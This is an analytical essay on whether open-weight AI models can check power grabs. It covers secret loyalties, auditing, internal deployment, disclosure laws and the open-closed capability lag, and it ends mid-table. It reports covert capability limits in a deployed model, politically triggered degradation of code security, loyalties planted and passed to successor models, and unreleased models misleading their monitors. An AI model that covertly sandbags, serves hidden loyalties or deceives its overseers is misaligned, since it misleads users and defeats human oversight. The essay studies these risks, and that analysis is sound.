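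The auditor still has to get the examples, and there may not be any before the first incident. Kaneko's proof also doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights directly or manipulate the randomness in training. It is therefore more reassuring about an outsider who slips bad data into a training set than about a lab's own staff, who control the whole process and are the most likely to plant a loyalty.

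### What auditors have found in published models

Audits of open-weight models in real use have found political slant and some strange behaviour that appears only under certain conditions. In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models it tested. The centre had a political interest in the comparison, but anyone can download the models and repeat the test.

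In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike found that adding irrelevant details about the customer to a request could make DeepSeek-R1 write less secure code. The model normally produced code with serious vulnerabilities 19 per cent of the time, but this rose to 27.2 per cent when the request mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. The model also refused 45 per cent of requests for software for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, sometimes after planning the code in full. CrowdStrike ran the published weights itself, so it could rule out filters in DeepSeek's own service as the cause.

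CrowdStrike did not conclude that DeepSeek had planted a backdoor, though the behaviour looks much like one with a political trigger. It suggested that training the model to follow official Chinese values might have taught it to associate certain topics with negative behaviour in general. The weights show that the behaviour exists, but DeepSeek still holds the training records that might show whether anyone intended it. A similar question arose about a closed model in July 2025, when people noticed that xAI's Grok 4 consulted Elon Musk's stated views before answering some political questions. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* reports that xAI called this unintended. Outsiders noticed the behaviour without the weights because it was frequent and fairly easy to see.

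### Is the audited model the one in use?

An audit covers only one set of weights. A developer could publish a clean model and give an altered version to the army or a single ministry. Someone therefore has to show that the system in use runs the audited weights.

A cryptographic hash solves part of this problem. It is a fingerprint of a file, calculated with a public formula such as the widely used SHA-256, which produces 256 bits. Changing one number in the weights produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same one. If an auditor publishes the fingerprint of the file they tested, anyone with a copy can check that theirs is identical.

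Matching fingerprints show that two people have the same file, not that the file is safe. They also don't show which file a remote server is using, because a dishonest operator can send the expected fingerprint while running something else. Even a harmless change, such as compressing a model to run on cheaper chips, changes its fingerprint, so the auditors have to test the compressed version or check how it was made.

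An advantage of open weights is that people who run a model themselves can avoid most of this by checking the file before loading it. For a service, an independent inspector would have to examine the machines, or the operator could use chips that produce a signed record of what they load. Outsiders can also compare a service's answers with those of the published weights. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared 31 commercial offerings of Meta's Llama models with the originals and found that 11 gave measurably different answers. Such a test can catch a general change but could easily miss a narrow loyalty. Lamerton and Roger's main loyal models, for example, were almost indistinguishable from their original versions in ordinary conversation.

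### Claude Fable 5

A dispute over Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 showed how a developer can change a model's behaviour without changing its main weights. Anthropic released the model on 9 June with a 319-page system card, a document describing its tests and safeguards. One paragraph disclosed that the service would deliberately give weaker help with some work on frontier AI, such as building the systems that train large models, without telling the user. For sensitive questions about biology or cybersecurity, the service openly switched to a less capable model. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic expected the hidden limits to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic.

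Researchers objected within hours. Howard complained that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried, which would increase the imbalance of power. Anthropic argued that its terms already banned customers from using Claude to build competing models, and that hidden limits would avoid helping those most willing to break them. On 10 June it apologised and promised to make the limits visible. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that flagged requests would now go openly to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic revised the passage on 11 June, according to its *System Card* (2026).

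Anthropic had published the policy, so this was not a secret loyalty in the full sense. But the effect on an individual user was close to what Davidson and colleagues describe, because the system appeared to do its best while protecting its owner's lead.

Open weights would probably not have revealed the policy. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the original passage, which listed three example methods. One was to modify the user's prompt, which the service's software can do before the prompt reaches the model. Another was to add steering vectors, sets of numbers that shift the model's activations while it runs. The third was a form of fine-tuning that changes or adds only a small number of weights, which a company can store separately and apply only to flagged requests. Anthropic could have published the main weights of Fable 5 and kept everything these methods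 needed on its own servers, so an auditor might have found no sign of the policy in the published file.

Outsiders could have compared a published copy of the model with the service, but only prompts on the right subject could have revealed the hidden limits. If an auditor had sent 1,000 prompts that resembled ordinary traffic, the chance of at least one triggering the limits would have been about 26 per cent, and the only symptom would have been a somewhat worse answer. People running their own copy would have avoided the limits without learning that they existed. Outsiders found out because Anthropic described the policy in a document and somebody read that passage. A company that wanted to keep such a policy secret could have left the description out.

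## What can released models reveal about models kept inside the labs?

Customers could at least use Claude Fable 5 and read Anthropic's description of it. Outsiders can't use a model that a developer keeps to itself or read a description of it, and anyone at a lab who wanted to seize power would most likely rely on such a model. Released models give outsiders practice in examining AI and show roughly what a developer could do some months earlier, but they reveal almost nothing about how an unreleased model behaves or whom it serves.

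### Why plotters would use an unreleased model

The strongest model usually exists inside the company first, and it may have fewer guardrails there. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes "helpful-only" models, which developers use for research and which comply with every request, including harmful ones. Internal deployment, meaning a developer's own use of a model it has not released, can also involve far more access than any customer gets. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that employees may be able to rewrite an internal model's standing instructions, and that the model may be able to change experimental code and start training runs.

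An unreleased model is also easier to hide afterwards. Davidson hopes that testing stored weights later might expose a plot, but that only works if somebody kept a copy. If the model never left the company, the plotters may be able to delete every copy.

Suppose a chief executive wants future AI systems to serve them secretly. They can start by putting the newest model to work on the company's own projects, as companies already do. The company then hands over more and more of its AI research to AI. Kwon and Casper cite statements by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI was generating about 90 per cent of the company's internal code and that Claude was playing a "very active role in designing the next Claude". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set goals of an automated research intern by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. For a chief executive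 with a secret plan, having fewer people involved in the research matters as much as any increase in its speed.

Anyone who wants to plant a loyalty in a model currently has to get it past the colleagues who prepare training data, review code and test the finished model. Stix and colleagues describe human review of AI-written code as current best practice, but expect that AI may soon write code faster than people can check it. If AI systems that obey the chief executive also do the reviewing, there may be nobody left to object. Davidson and colleagues consider a lab's leaders most dangerous once they have replaced their staff with such systems.

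The internal model could then pass the loyalty on to its successors. Stix and colleagues imagine that a single employee might also do this, by making small changes to the training data or the measures used in testing so that each new model stays loyal to that employee. Outsiders might never see the model that did the tampering, but if the developer published the weights of a descendant, they could look for the loyalty there. They would not know what to look for, though, and auditors have done worst in that situation. The descendant that mattered most might also be running military equipment, in which case nobody would publish its weights.

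Much of this is conjecture. Stix and colleagues say they know of no public evidence about what internal systems have permission to do, and the loyalties researchers have planted in models so far are narrow. The early steps of the argument are much better supported than the last. Companies use unreleased models, and those models help build new ones.

### How long models stay inside

Stix and colleagues searched for documented intervals between internal use and release, and found very few:

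| Model | What is known about its time inside the company |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4 | Available internally for six months before release |
| OpenAI's Voice Engine, which generates speech | Finished in late 2022, made public in early 2024 |
| An Anthropic model | As capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, according to an employee; ChatGPT came out that November |
| Meta's TestGen-LLM, which writes software tests | Used only inside Meta, for Instagram and Facebook |

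These cases are old and a poor guide to the present. They also leave out the models that matter most here, because outsiders can measure an interval only after it has ended. A model that a company has used for two years and never mentioned would be missing from them. A long interval also doesn't suggest bad intentions. OpenAI held back Voice Engine partly to work on safeguards, and Stix and colleagues commend it for that.

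They expect companies to keep more of their models in-house, for two reasons. A model that can do the work of AI researchers may earn its owner more by speeding up the next model than by serving customers. And in a race where the winner might take the whole market, a release gives competitors something to learn from. Safe Superintelligence has said its first product will be a safe superintelligence, so everything it builds before then will presumably stay unreleased.

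Safety has since become another reason to withhold models. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) that both companies have models far more powerful than those they have released. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. Many employees no longer believe that anyone can release these models safely, because the models have been difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Some models have hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Staff are debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and whether to train new ones at all.

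OpenAI's spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Those requirements address concerns about releasing a dangerous model, but not about using one internally. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of a model. Anthropic had already delayed the first stage of training for one recent model to improve security, and said it might hold back again even if doing so put it at a disadvantage.

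Mills relied on anonymous sources and gave no measure of the gap between internal and public models. Still, the companies' results confirm that the unreleased models are very strong. An Anthropic mathematician used a research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce hundreds of other proofs. The people Mills interviewed mainly feared losing control of AI, not a coup by their employers. But if the companies respond by keeping their best models to themselves, they will create the exclusive access that worries Davidson and colleagues, though for a respectable reason. Mills describes one proposal under which companies would keep frontier models internal and give outsiders access through products for business, science and mathematics, so customers would benefit from models they could not examine.

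None of this information came from published weights. Employees talked to a journalist, the companies announced their successes, and some unreleased models caused damage that outsiders could see, such as the hack of Hugging Face. Of these sources, only employees are likely to notice a plot before it succeeds, and a company that automates its research will have fewer employees.

### What companies have to disclose

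Governments can require companies to report on models that nobody outside the company has seen. California began to do so on 1 January 2026, when the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect. *California SB 53* (2025) places its main duties on developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

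Such a developer has to publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover how the developer reviews that risk when it decides to "deploy a frontier model or use it extensively internally". The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The public can't read these summaries because they are exempt from California's public records law.

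Kwon and Casper identify several weaknesses in the act. It does not define "extensively", so a company has to decide for itself when experiments have become regulated use. The state receives summaries rather than test results, and no independent body checks them. A model may also change a great deal between summaries if the company keeps training it. The public receives even less information than the state. A developer must publish a report on a particular model when it deploys that model, which the act defines as making it available to a third party. Publishing a model's weights therefore triggers a public report that is not required for a model kept inside the company.

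More seriously, a company could comply with SB 53 without ever assessing whether its model could help someone seize power. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident in which a model does one of three things: gives expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision; or evades the control of its developer or user. A model that helped a chief executive plan a takeover might do none of these. It would be obeying its developer, under close human supervision.

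The act offers somewhat more protection against rogue employees. A company must describe how it secures unreleased weights against unauthorised changes, including changes by its own staff. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can count as a reportable incident if it clearly increases a catastrophic risk. But a chief executive can authorise a change to the weights. The whistleblower section is probably the best protection against a plot by company leaders, though only while the company still employs people to manage the risk of critical safety incidents. The section covers those employees and gives them an anonymous way to report concerns within the company.

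New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses almost the same definitions as California's law and the same phrase about extensive internal use. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments on 27 March 2026, and the amended version takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). New York will be stricter in some respects. Developers will need the regulator's agreement to send their confidential summaries less often than every three months, and they will have 72 hours to report a critical incident, compared with 15 days in California. They must also register with the state and, if privately held, name every owner of 5 per cent or more. Kwon and Casper note that regulators will learn from this which companies to watch, but not which models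 those companies have. They also found no whistleblower protection in the act.

The European Union's rules extend further into development but are less clear about purely internal models. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers can comply with the EU's AI Act. Signing the code is voluntary, but regulators will presume that companies that follow it are obeying the law, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Signatories must assess serious risks "along the entire model lifecycle", with lighter tests at intervals during development and a full assessment at least before "placing the model on the market". The EU's AI Office receives each company's unredacted general safety framework, but it gets a detailed report on a particular model only when the company places that model on the market.

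Under the EU's AI Act, internal use can sometimes count as placing a model on the market. The European Commission's *General FAQ* includes use in internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A recital to the act exempts models used for "purely internal processes" that meet neither condition, but states that models posing systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations", as quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Apollo Research argues that the most advanced internal models will usually fall under the act, because companies build them into larger systems before using them. In January 2026, Kwon and Casper described key boundaries of these rules as untested. A lab that used an unreleased model only for research in the United States could reasonably argue that it had not placed the model on the European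 market.

California may soon go further. On 18 November 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom's office published recommendations in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). If enacted, they would require independent safety testing during training and development as well as deployment. They would also let the state order a company to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency, and let it limit the use of AI that designs its own successors. On 7 December, state lawmakers introduced a package of bills that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). One bill, the Assure Act, would place outside safety auditors in major AI companies and extend the state's rules to model development, as Washenko (2026) reported in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors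 in major AI companies*.

Auditors inside a lab could examine the systems the company is using now, which nobody can do by studying a published model. Kwon and Casper compare this to nuclear power, where the US regulator has on-site inspectors with live access to monitoring data. Whether AI auditors would catch a plot depends on their instructions. If they looked only for catastrophic risks as SB 53 defines them, they could approve a model that was loyal to the chief executive. To find such a loyalty, they would need the training data and training code as well as the weights. Davidson and colleagues recommend that auditors examine all three.

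### What experience with open models can contribute

Supporters of open weights have a good partial answer, which is that auditors need models to practise on and most researchers can't use secret ones. Lamerton and Roger's experiments, for example, depended on an open model. Without open weights, the labs would employ nearly everyone who knew how to audit a model, and a state that wanted independent auditors would have to hire them from the companies they were supposed to inspect. People who have studied open models can also tell a legislature what to ask for. Kwon and Casper note that a legal power to demand information doesn't help officials much if they don't know what to request.

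That experience becomes useful only once somebody gets access to the internal model by other means, such as an inspector entering the lab, an employee leaking the weights, or the company releasing the model. Even then, it may transfer badly, because a method that works on a modest open model could fail on a much stronger one that can tell when it is being tested. The people who spoke to Mills described models that already mislead their monitors. Davidson and colleagues expect secret loyalties to be especially hard to detect when a lab is technically far ahead of its overseers.

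A released model can sometimes provide a clue about a secret one. Meta distilled the open Muse Glimmer from the closed Muse Spark, and distillation can pass on traits as well as skills. If auditors found that Glimmer favoured a particular politician, they would have good reason to demand to inspect Spark. They would learn little from finding no such bias, because a small model may not inherit the larger model's loyalty, and a careful developer could remove the evidence before release.

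Open models might also weaken a company's incentive for secrecy, because its leaders would gain less power from keeping a model to themselves if anyone could download one nearly as good. But cheap open models also reduce what a company can earn by selling access to its own. If automated research is worth more than those sales, the company might release less and use its best models internally. Open models discourage secrecy only while they are nearly as capable as the hidden ones, and the employees who spoke to Mills described a wide gap even between their companies' own internal and public models.

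## Can open models that trail the frontier hold the leader in check?

Most estimates from 2026 put the best open-weight models four to ten months behind the best closed ones. A model that far behind can still do a lot for people resisting a power grab, because many of their tasks don't require the best model. It helps much less in a direct contest with a stronger model, and the same lag in months becomes a larger disadvantage as AI progress speeds up.

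### How researchers measure the lag

Researchers usually measure how far open models trail by taking the best open-weight model and finding how long ago a closed model first did as well. Edwards and Emberson (2026) did this for the research group Epoch AI in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, using an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, they took the open model with the highest score and found the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months. This test favours open models, because an open model counts as having caught up if it scores higher in just 5 per cent of random resamplings of the scores. When Edwards and Emberson required a strictly higher score, the lag rose to six months.

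*How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, sets a series of score thresholds on each of 17 benchmarks. For each threshold, it measures the time between the first closed model to reach it and the first open model to do so. OpenAI's o1-preview reached several thresholds in September 2024, and DeepSeek R1 reached the same ones in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compares the abilities of Chinese and American AI models over time, using a method from the statistics of school exams. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). It then finds the values of θ and δ that best fit the results.

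*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in July 2026, compares open and closed models on hacking. UK AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, such as working out what a program does without its source code. It also had them attack simulated networks. One of these, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, matched closed models from February on the short tasks and one from November 2025 on that network. UK AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has only a few such simulations.

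Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists two later estimates, which the table includes.

| Source and date | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro in five fields, from mathematics to hacking | About 8 months |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | General index | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter rule |
| *How far behind are open models* | 17 benchmarks | 8–10 months on private tests, 4–6 on public ones |
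| UK AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model | 6–7 months |

### Why the estimates disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of test. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with closed models about two months old, while CAISI put it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, V4 Pro scored 90 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96 per cent. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test of rewriting programs in another language, the scores were 44 and 78 per cent. Developers can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident, but not on questions they have never seen.

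The private tests may still overstate how well open models perform. *How far behind are open models* speculates that the gap is even wider in real work, because the big closed labs learn from more paying customers. The tests can also understate performance, because testers who want to keep their questions private often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, where a faulty set-up can lower the score.

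The sources disagree about the trend as well. UK AISI found that open models' lag in hacking had narrowed from the six to ten months it measured through most of 2025. Epoch AI's figure for the overall lag rose from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four in early 2026. According to *How far behind are open models*, the gap was smallest when DeepSeek R1 came out in January 2025 and has grown since.

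All these figures measure the age of the closed models that open models have now matched, so they leave out any lead that open models have not yet closed. UK AISI compared GLM-5.2 with models from before April 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever recorded. It warned that its estimate does not predict whether open models will repeat those jumps. Someone facing a leader today needs to know how long open models will take to catch up with it, which no one can measure yet.

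A lag in months also doesn't show how much better the leading model is. The data page *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compares models on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. In June 2026, the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. By then Anthropic had Claude Fable 5, which scored 60.

### Kimi K3

The Chinese company Moonshot narrowed that difference on 16 July 2026, when it launched Kimi K3. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave K3 57 points, the third-highest score on the index, and judged it comparable to GPT-5.5, released less than three months earlier. K3 also ranked first in a test of automating office software. Moonshot first offered K3 only through its own service and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Artificial Analysis has since listed K3 as an open-weight model and Kimi K3.1 Pro as its successor.

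K3 did much worse at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested whether it could exploit 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. The most capable American models, tested with their safeguards off, used an average of 20 of the flaws to run any code they liked on the target machine, which is an attacker's ideal result. K3 did not achieve this on any of them. In "The Last Ones", K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models.

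A coup in which the attacker hacks an army's robots would depend on the skill K3 lacked, though someone who looked only at the general index would have concluded that open models had almost caught up. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued in *Import AI 465* (2026) that open models can look very strong on the surface but sometimes generalise less well than proprietary ones. His company sells closed models, but the K3 results fit his description. The difference may matter less for commercial work. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) consider K3 and GLM-5.3 capable of many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue.

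### The time before release

Published estimates measure the gap from a closed model's release, but its developer had the model earlier. Suppose the best open model matches a closed model that was released five months ago, and the developer had been using that model for three months before release. The open model is then eight months behind what the developer had. Edwards and Emberson acknowledge that their figure probably understates the true gap whenever labs are holding back stronger models. Nobody outside the labs knows how much to add, but adding the six months that OpenAI had GPT-4 before releasing it would more than double Epoch AI's four-month average.

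### What keeps open models close

Open developers have kept up while using far less computing power for training. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, about a tenth of Epoch's speculative estimate for GPT-5. K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored only about two points lower on the index.

A developer can save money through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a competitor's model. It pays for those answers but not for the research behind them. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Fable 5 had been public for only five weeks when Moonshot released K3, so if the accusation is true, distillation probably shaped only the last part of K3's training.

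The Decoder suggests that distillation could also explain why K3 was so weak at hacking. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for cyberattacks, so a collection of Claude's answers would contain few examples to learn from. This is a guess, but a follower can distill only the answers the leader is willing to sell, so it can't use distillation to copy a model the leader keeps to itself.

Published research helps followers too. DeepSeek described how it trained R1, and other developers could use the method. The leading labs now guard such knowledge closely. When the AI evaluation organisation METR wrote about Anthropic's research in November 2026, Anthropic removed much of the evidence to keep out "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

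Open developers also have commercial reasons to publish, since a company that trails the leaders can win users by giving its weights away. Those reasons may weaken as the company catches up. Epoch AI lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through a service, although Alibaba publishes other models. Moonshot charged $15 per million tokens (roughly, pieces of words) of K3's output, up from $4 for its previous model.

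A single closed release can undo months of catching up. *Over eight months of progress in two* uses scores read off Anthropic's own graph. The score rose by about eight points between Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and Claude Mythos Preview in April, a gain that had previously taken roughly six months. Edwards and Emberson found an average gap of eight points between open and closed models, although Anthropic's version of the index is not directly comparable with the public one.

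### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The gap could grow much faster if the leading labs' own models accelerate their research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI.

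Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's central estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at 1.9 times the rate from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. METR was confident, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and it saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

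When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. The index may have understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the company's progress since, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than others do. Outsiders can't settle the question because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion about itself in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) that the lab found no significant speed-up, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate, and a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. The lab attributed Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more computing power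 and organisational investment.

The evidence conflicts most on the effect of AI-written code. AI writes much of the code at both companies, yet METR thinks this kind of help has nearly doubled Anthropic's pace, while Google saw no such effect. Both could be right, since they studied different labs using different internal measures. AI might also have kept Google's progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed. In November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* that AI systems helping to improve themselves had been a major factor in the quality of the Gemini 4 models and the speed of their release (Faisal, 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*). That is hard to reconcile with the October report. Google released four Gemini 4 models in five weeks, but faster releases don't necessarily mean faster progress.

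In August, METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found no appreciable acceleration in published work on making algorithms more efficient, which METR called "somewhat of a puzzle". The labs may be keeping their best improvements secret, so the public record doesn't settle the matter either. On balance, some acceleration at Anthropic seems likely, but its size is very uncertain, and other leading labs may not have sped up.

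Followers can also use AI in their research, including the open models they already have. But Anthropic's limits on Claude Fable 5 showed that they may not get as much help as the leader.

### What a six-month lag is worth

The faster capabilities improve, the larger the lead a given lag creates. If the leader's capability doubles every D months and the follower is L months behind on the same path, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2^(L/D). The figures below are illustrative and don't describe any real company. The last column adds three months of internal use to a six-month lag.

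| Leader's capability doubles every | Lead with a 6-month lag | Lead with a 9-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 times | 1.7 times |
| 4 months | 2.8 times | 4.8 times |
| 2 months | 8 times | 23 times |
| 1 month | 64 times | 512 times |

If capability doubles every four months, a follower six months behind has a bit more than a third of the leader's capability. If it doubles every month, the same lag leaves the follower with less than a sixtieth. The follower would then have to cut its lag to six weeks to keep the leader's advantage at 2.8 times, as in the first case.

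Capability has no natural unit, so these ratios need care. One possible unit is METR's measure of the length of tasks a model can complete about half the time. By that measure, a 64-fold lead might mean that the leader's model can handle 64-hour projects while the follower's can handle only one-hour projects. That lead wouldn't necessarily give the leader 64 times as much power over other people. It might give far less, or it might let the leader complete the one project that decides a conflict.

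### When a weaker model is enough

Some tasks only require a model to reach a fixed level of ability. For example, once a model can reliably spot a well-understood security flaw, such as a program writing past the end of its allotted memory, the flaw doesn't become harder to find because a government has a better model. Checking a long bill for a clause that lets the president dismiss judges is similar. These tasks matter most for resisting democratic backsliding, where opponents need to notice what a leader is doing and explain it to courts and voters.

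Recognising propaganda can also be a threshold task. If a broadcast claims that the whole army has joined a coup, a modest model can check that claim against reports from individual barracks. But if the plotters use a stronger model to write propaganda that the modest one fails to recognise, the threshold rises, and detection depends on how capable the two models are relative to each other.

Open models are already capable enough for some important uses in cyber defence and attack. When OpenAI models tried to break into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company used open-weight models to defend itself, The Decoder reported. In October, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could attack Firefox by studying security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model produced working exploits for six releases for about $1,000 each. People resisting a government could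 use such a tool, and so could the government or a criminal.

Where failed attempts carry no penalty, a weaker model can also make up for a lower success rate by trying repeatedly. K3 completed "The Last Ones" in one of ten tries, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models. If its true success rate were one in ten and each try were independent, 22 tries would give it a 90 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Open models are also cheap to run. UK AISI estimated that a full-length attempt cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, while Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $85. Repeated attempts would be harder against real targets, because the simulation has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Repetition also wouldn't help with the V8 flaws if K3's chance of fully exploiting them is close to zero.

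Other outcomes depend more on the leader's advantage than on how capable the open model is in its own right. In cyber conflict, defenders with an older model can fix every flaw it finds, but an attacker with a better model will look for the ones it missed and may need only one. Weapons research also favours whoever is ahead, since a defence against last year's drones may not stop this year's.

An attacker's advantage in software might not last. A program has a limited number of flaws, and if defenders could find them all, a stronger model would have nothing left to exploit. Defenders would then only need a model good enough to find every flaw, even if it were weaker than the attacker's. Nobody has shown that an open model can do this for the large, changing systems that armies and governments depend on.

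### Does the lag give defenders time?

UK AISI sees the lag between closed and open models as useful "preparation time", because defenders who can use the best closed models can repair their systems before open models offer the same hacking capabilities without safeguards. If the lag stays at around six months, defenders know roughly how long they have to make those repairs.

This argument is about the danger from open models, so it supports a long lag, but open models can restrain a leader only if the lag is short. A stable lag of a few months might still give defenders time to fix the most serious flaws while preventing any company from keeping an exclusive capability for long. The best evidence for this view is Epoch AI's general index, on which the average lag stayed at three to four months from 2023 to early 2026 while closed models improved greatly. With a lag that short, a group that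 wanted to use its lead would have only a few months to act before its opponents had comparable tools.

The critics' best reply is that a six-month lead may be long enough to seize power. Plotters don't need to keep their advantage once they control the army, and the coups that Davidson and colleagues fear could take much less than six months. How long defenders have to prepare also depends on when they see the new capability and get access to it. When a lab releases a closed model, defenders can start repairing their systems that day. If the lab keeps the model for its own use, they may not learn what it can do until somebody uses it against them.

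## What besides a model does it take to resist a power grab?

Even an open model as good as the best closed one can't help resist a power grab unless somebody runs it and acts on its answers. Running it takes chips, electricity and skilled staff, and stopping a coup also takes people with legal authority or weapons. Publishing weights doesn't provide any of these, so it helps most when the opponents of a power grab already have them and lack only a capable model.

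### Why imitators can beat inventors

In *Profiting From Technological Innovation*, the economist David Teece (1986) asked why companies that invent something often earn less from it than their imitators. His explanation was that a product also needs complementary assets to have any effect, such as factories, sales staff and repair services. An inventor has time to acquire these if the product is hard to copy, but if it is easy to copy, most of the profit can go to whoever already controls the scarce ones.

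*Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of Teece's paper, uses the CAT scanner as its main example. The British company EMI invented it and began selling it in the United States in 1973. The machine was so sophisticated that hospitals needed more training and servicing than EMI could provide. General Electric and a smaller company, Technicare, already had the staff and the reputation with hospitals, and they could copy the scanner's essential features. By 1978 EMI had lost its lead. In 1979 its engineer Godfrey Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize for the invention, and the collapse of the scanner business forced EMI to accept a takeover.

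A published model is much easier to copy than a scanner, so by Teece's reasoning the advantage should pass to whoever owns the scarce assets needed to use it. But his example also partly supports publishing models, because General Electric could not have used its service network to challenge EMI if it had been unable to build a scanner. A free model greatly helps a party that has the other assets but lacks a model, and does little for a party without those assets.

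Resisting a coup also differs from competing in a market, because the resisters only have to make the coup fail and don't have to match the plotters. If soldiers follow whichever side they expect to win, a few officers with very few resources might stop the coup by publicly contradicting the plotters' announcement.

### Chips and energy

The chips needed to run a large model show how unequal the holders of a free file can be. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot's model card gives their format as 4-bit. The file therefore takes up:

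2.8 × 10¹² parameters × 4 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 1.4 × 10¹² bytes, or 1.4 terabytes

An accelerator is a chip specialised for AI. If each has 141 gigabytes of memory, as Nvidia's H200 does, the model needs at least ten. The table compares two imaginary owners.

| Chips owned | Copies at 10 chips each | Copies at 64 chips each |
|---|---|---|
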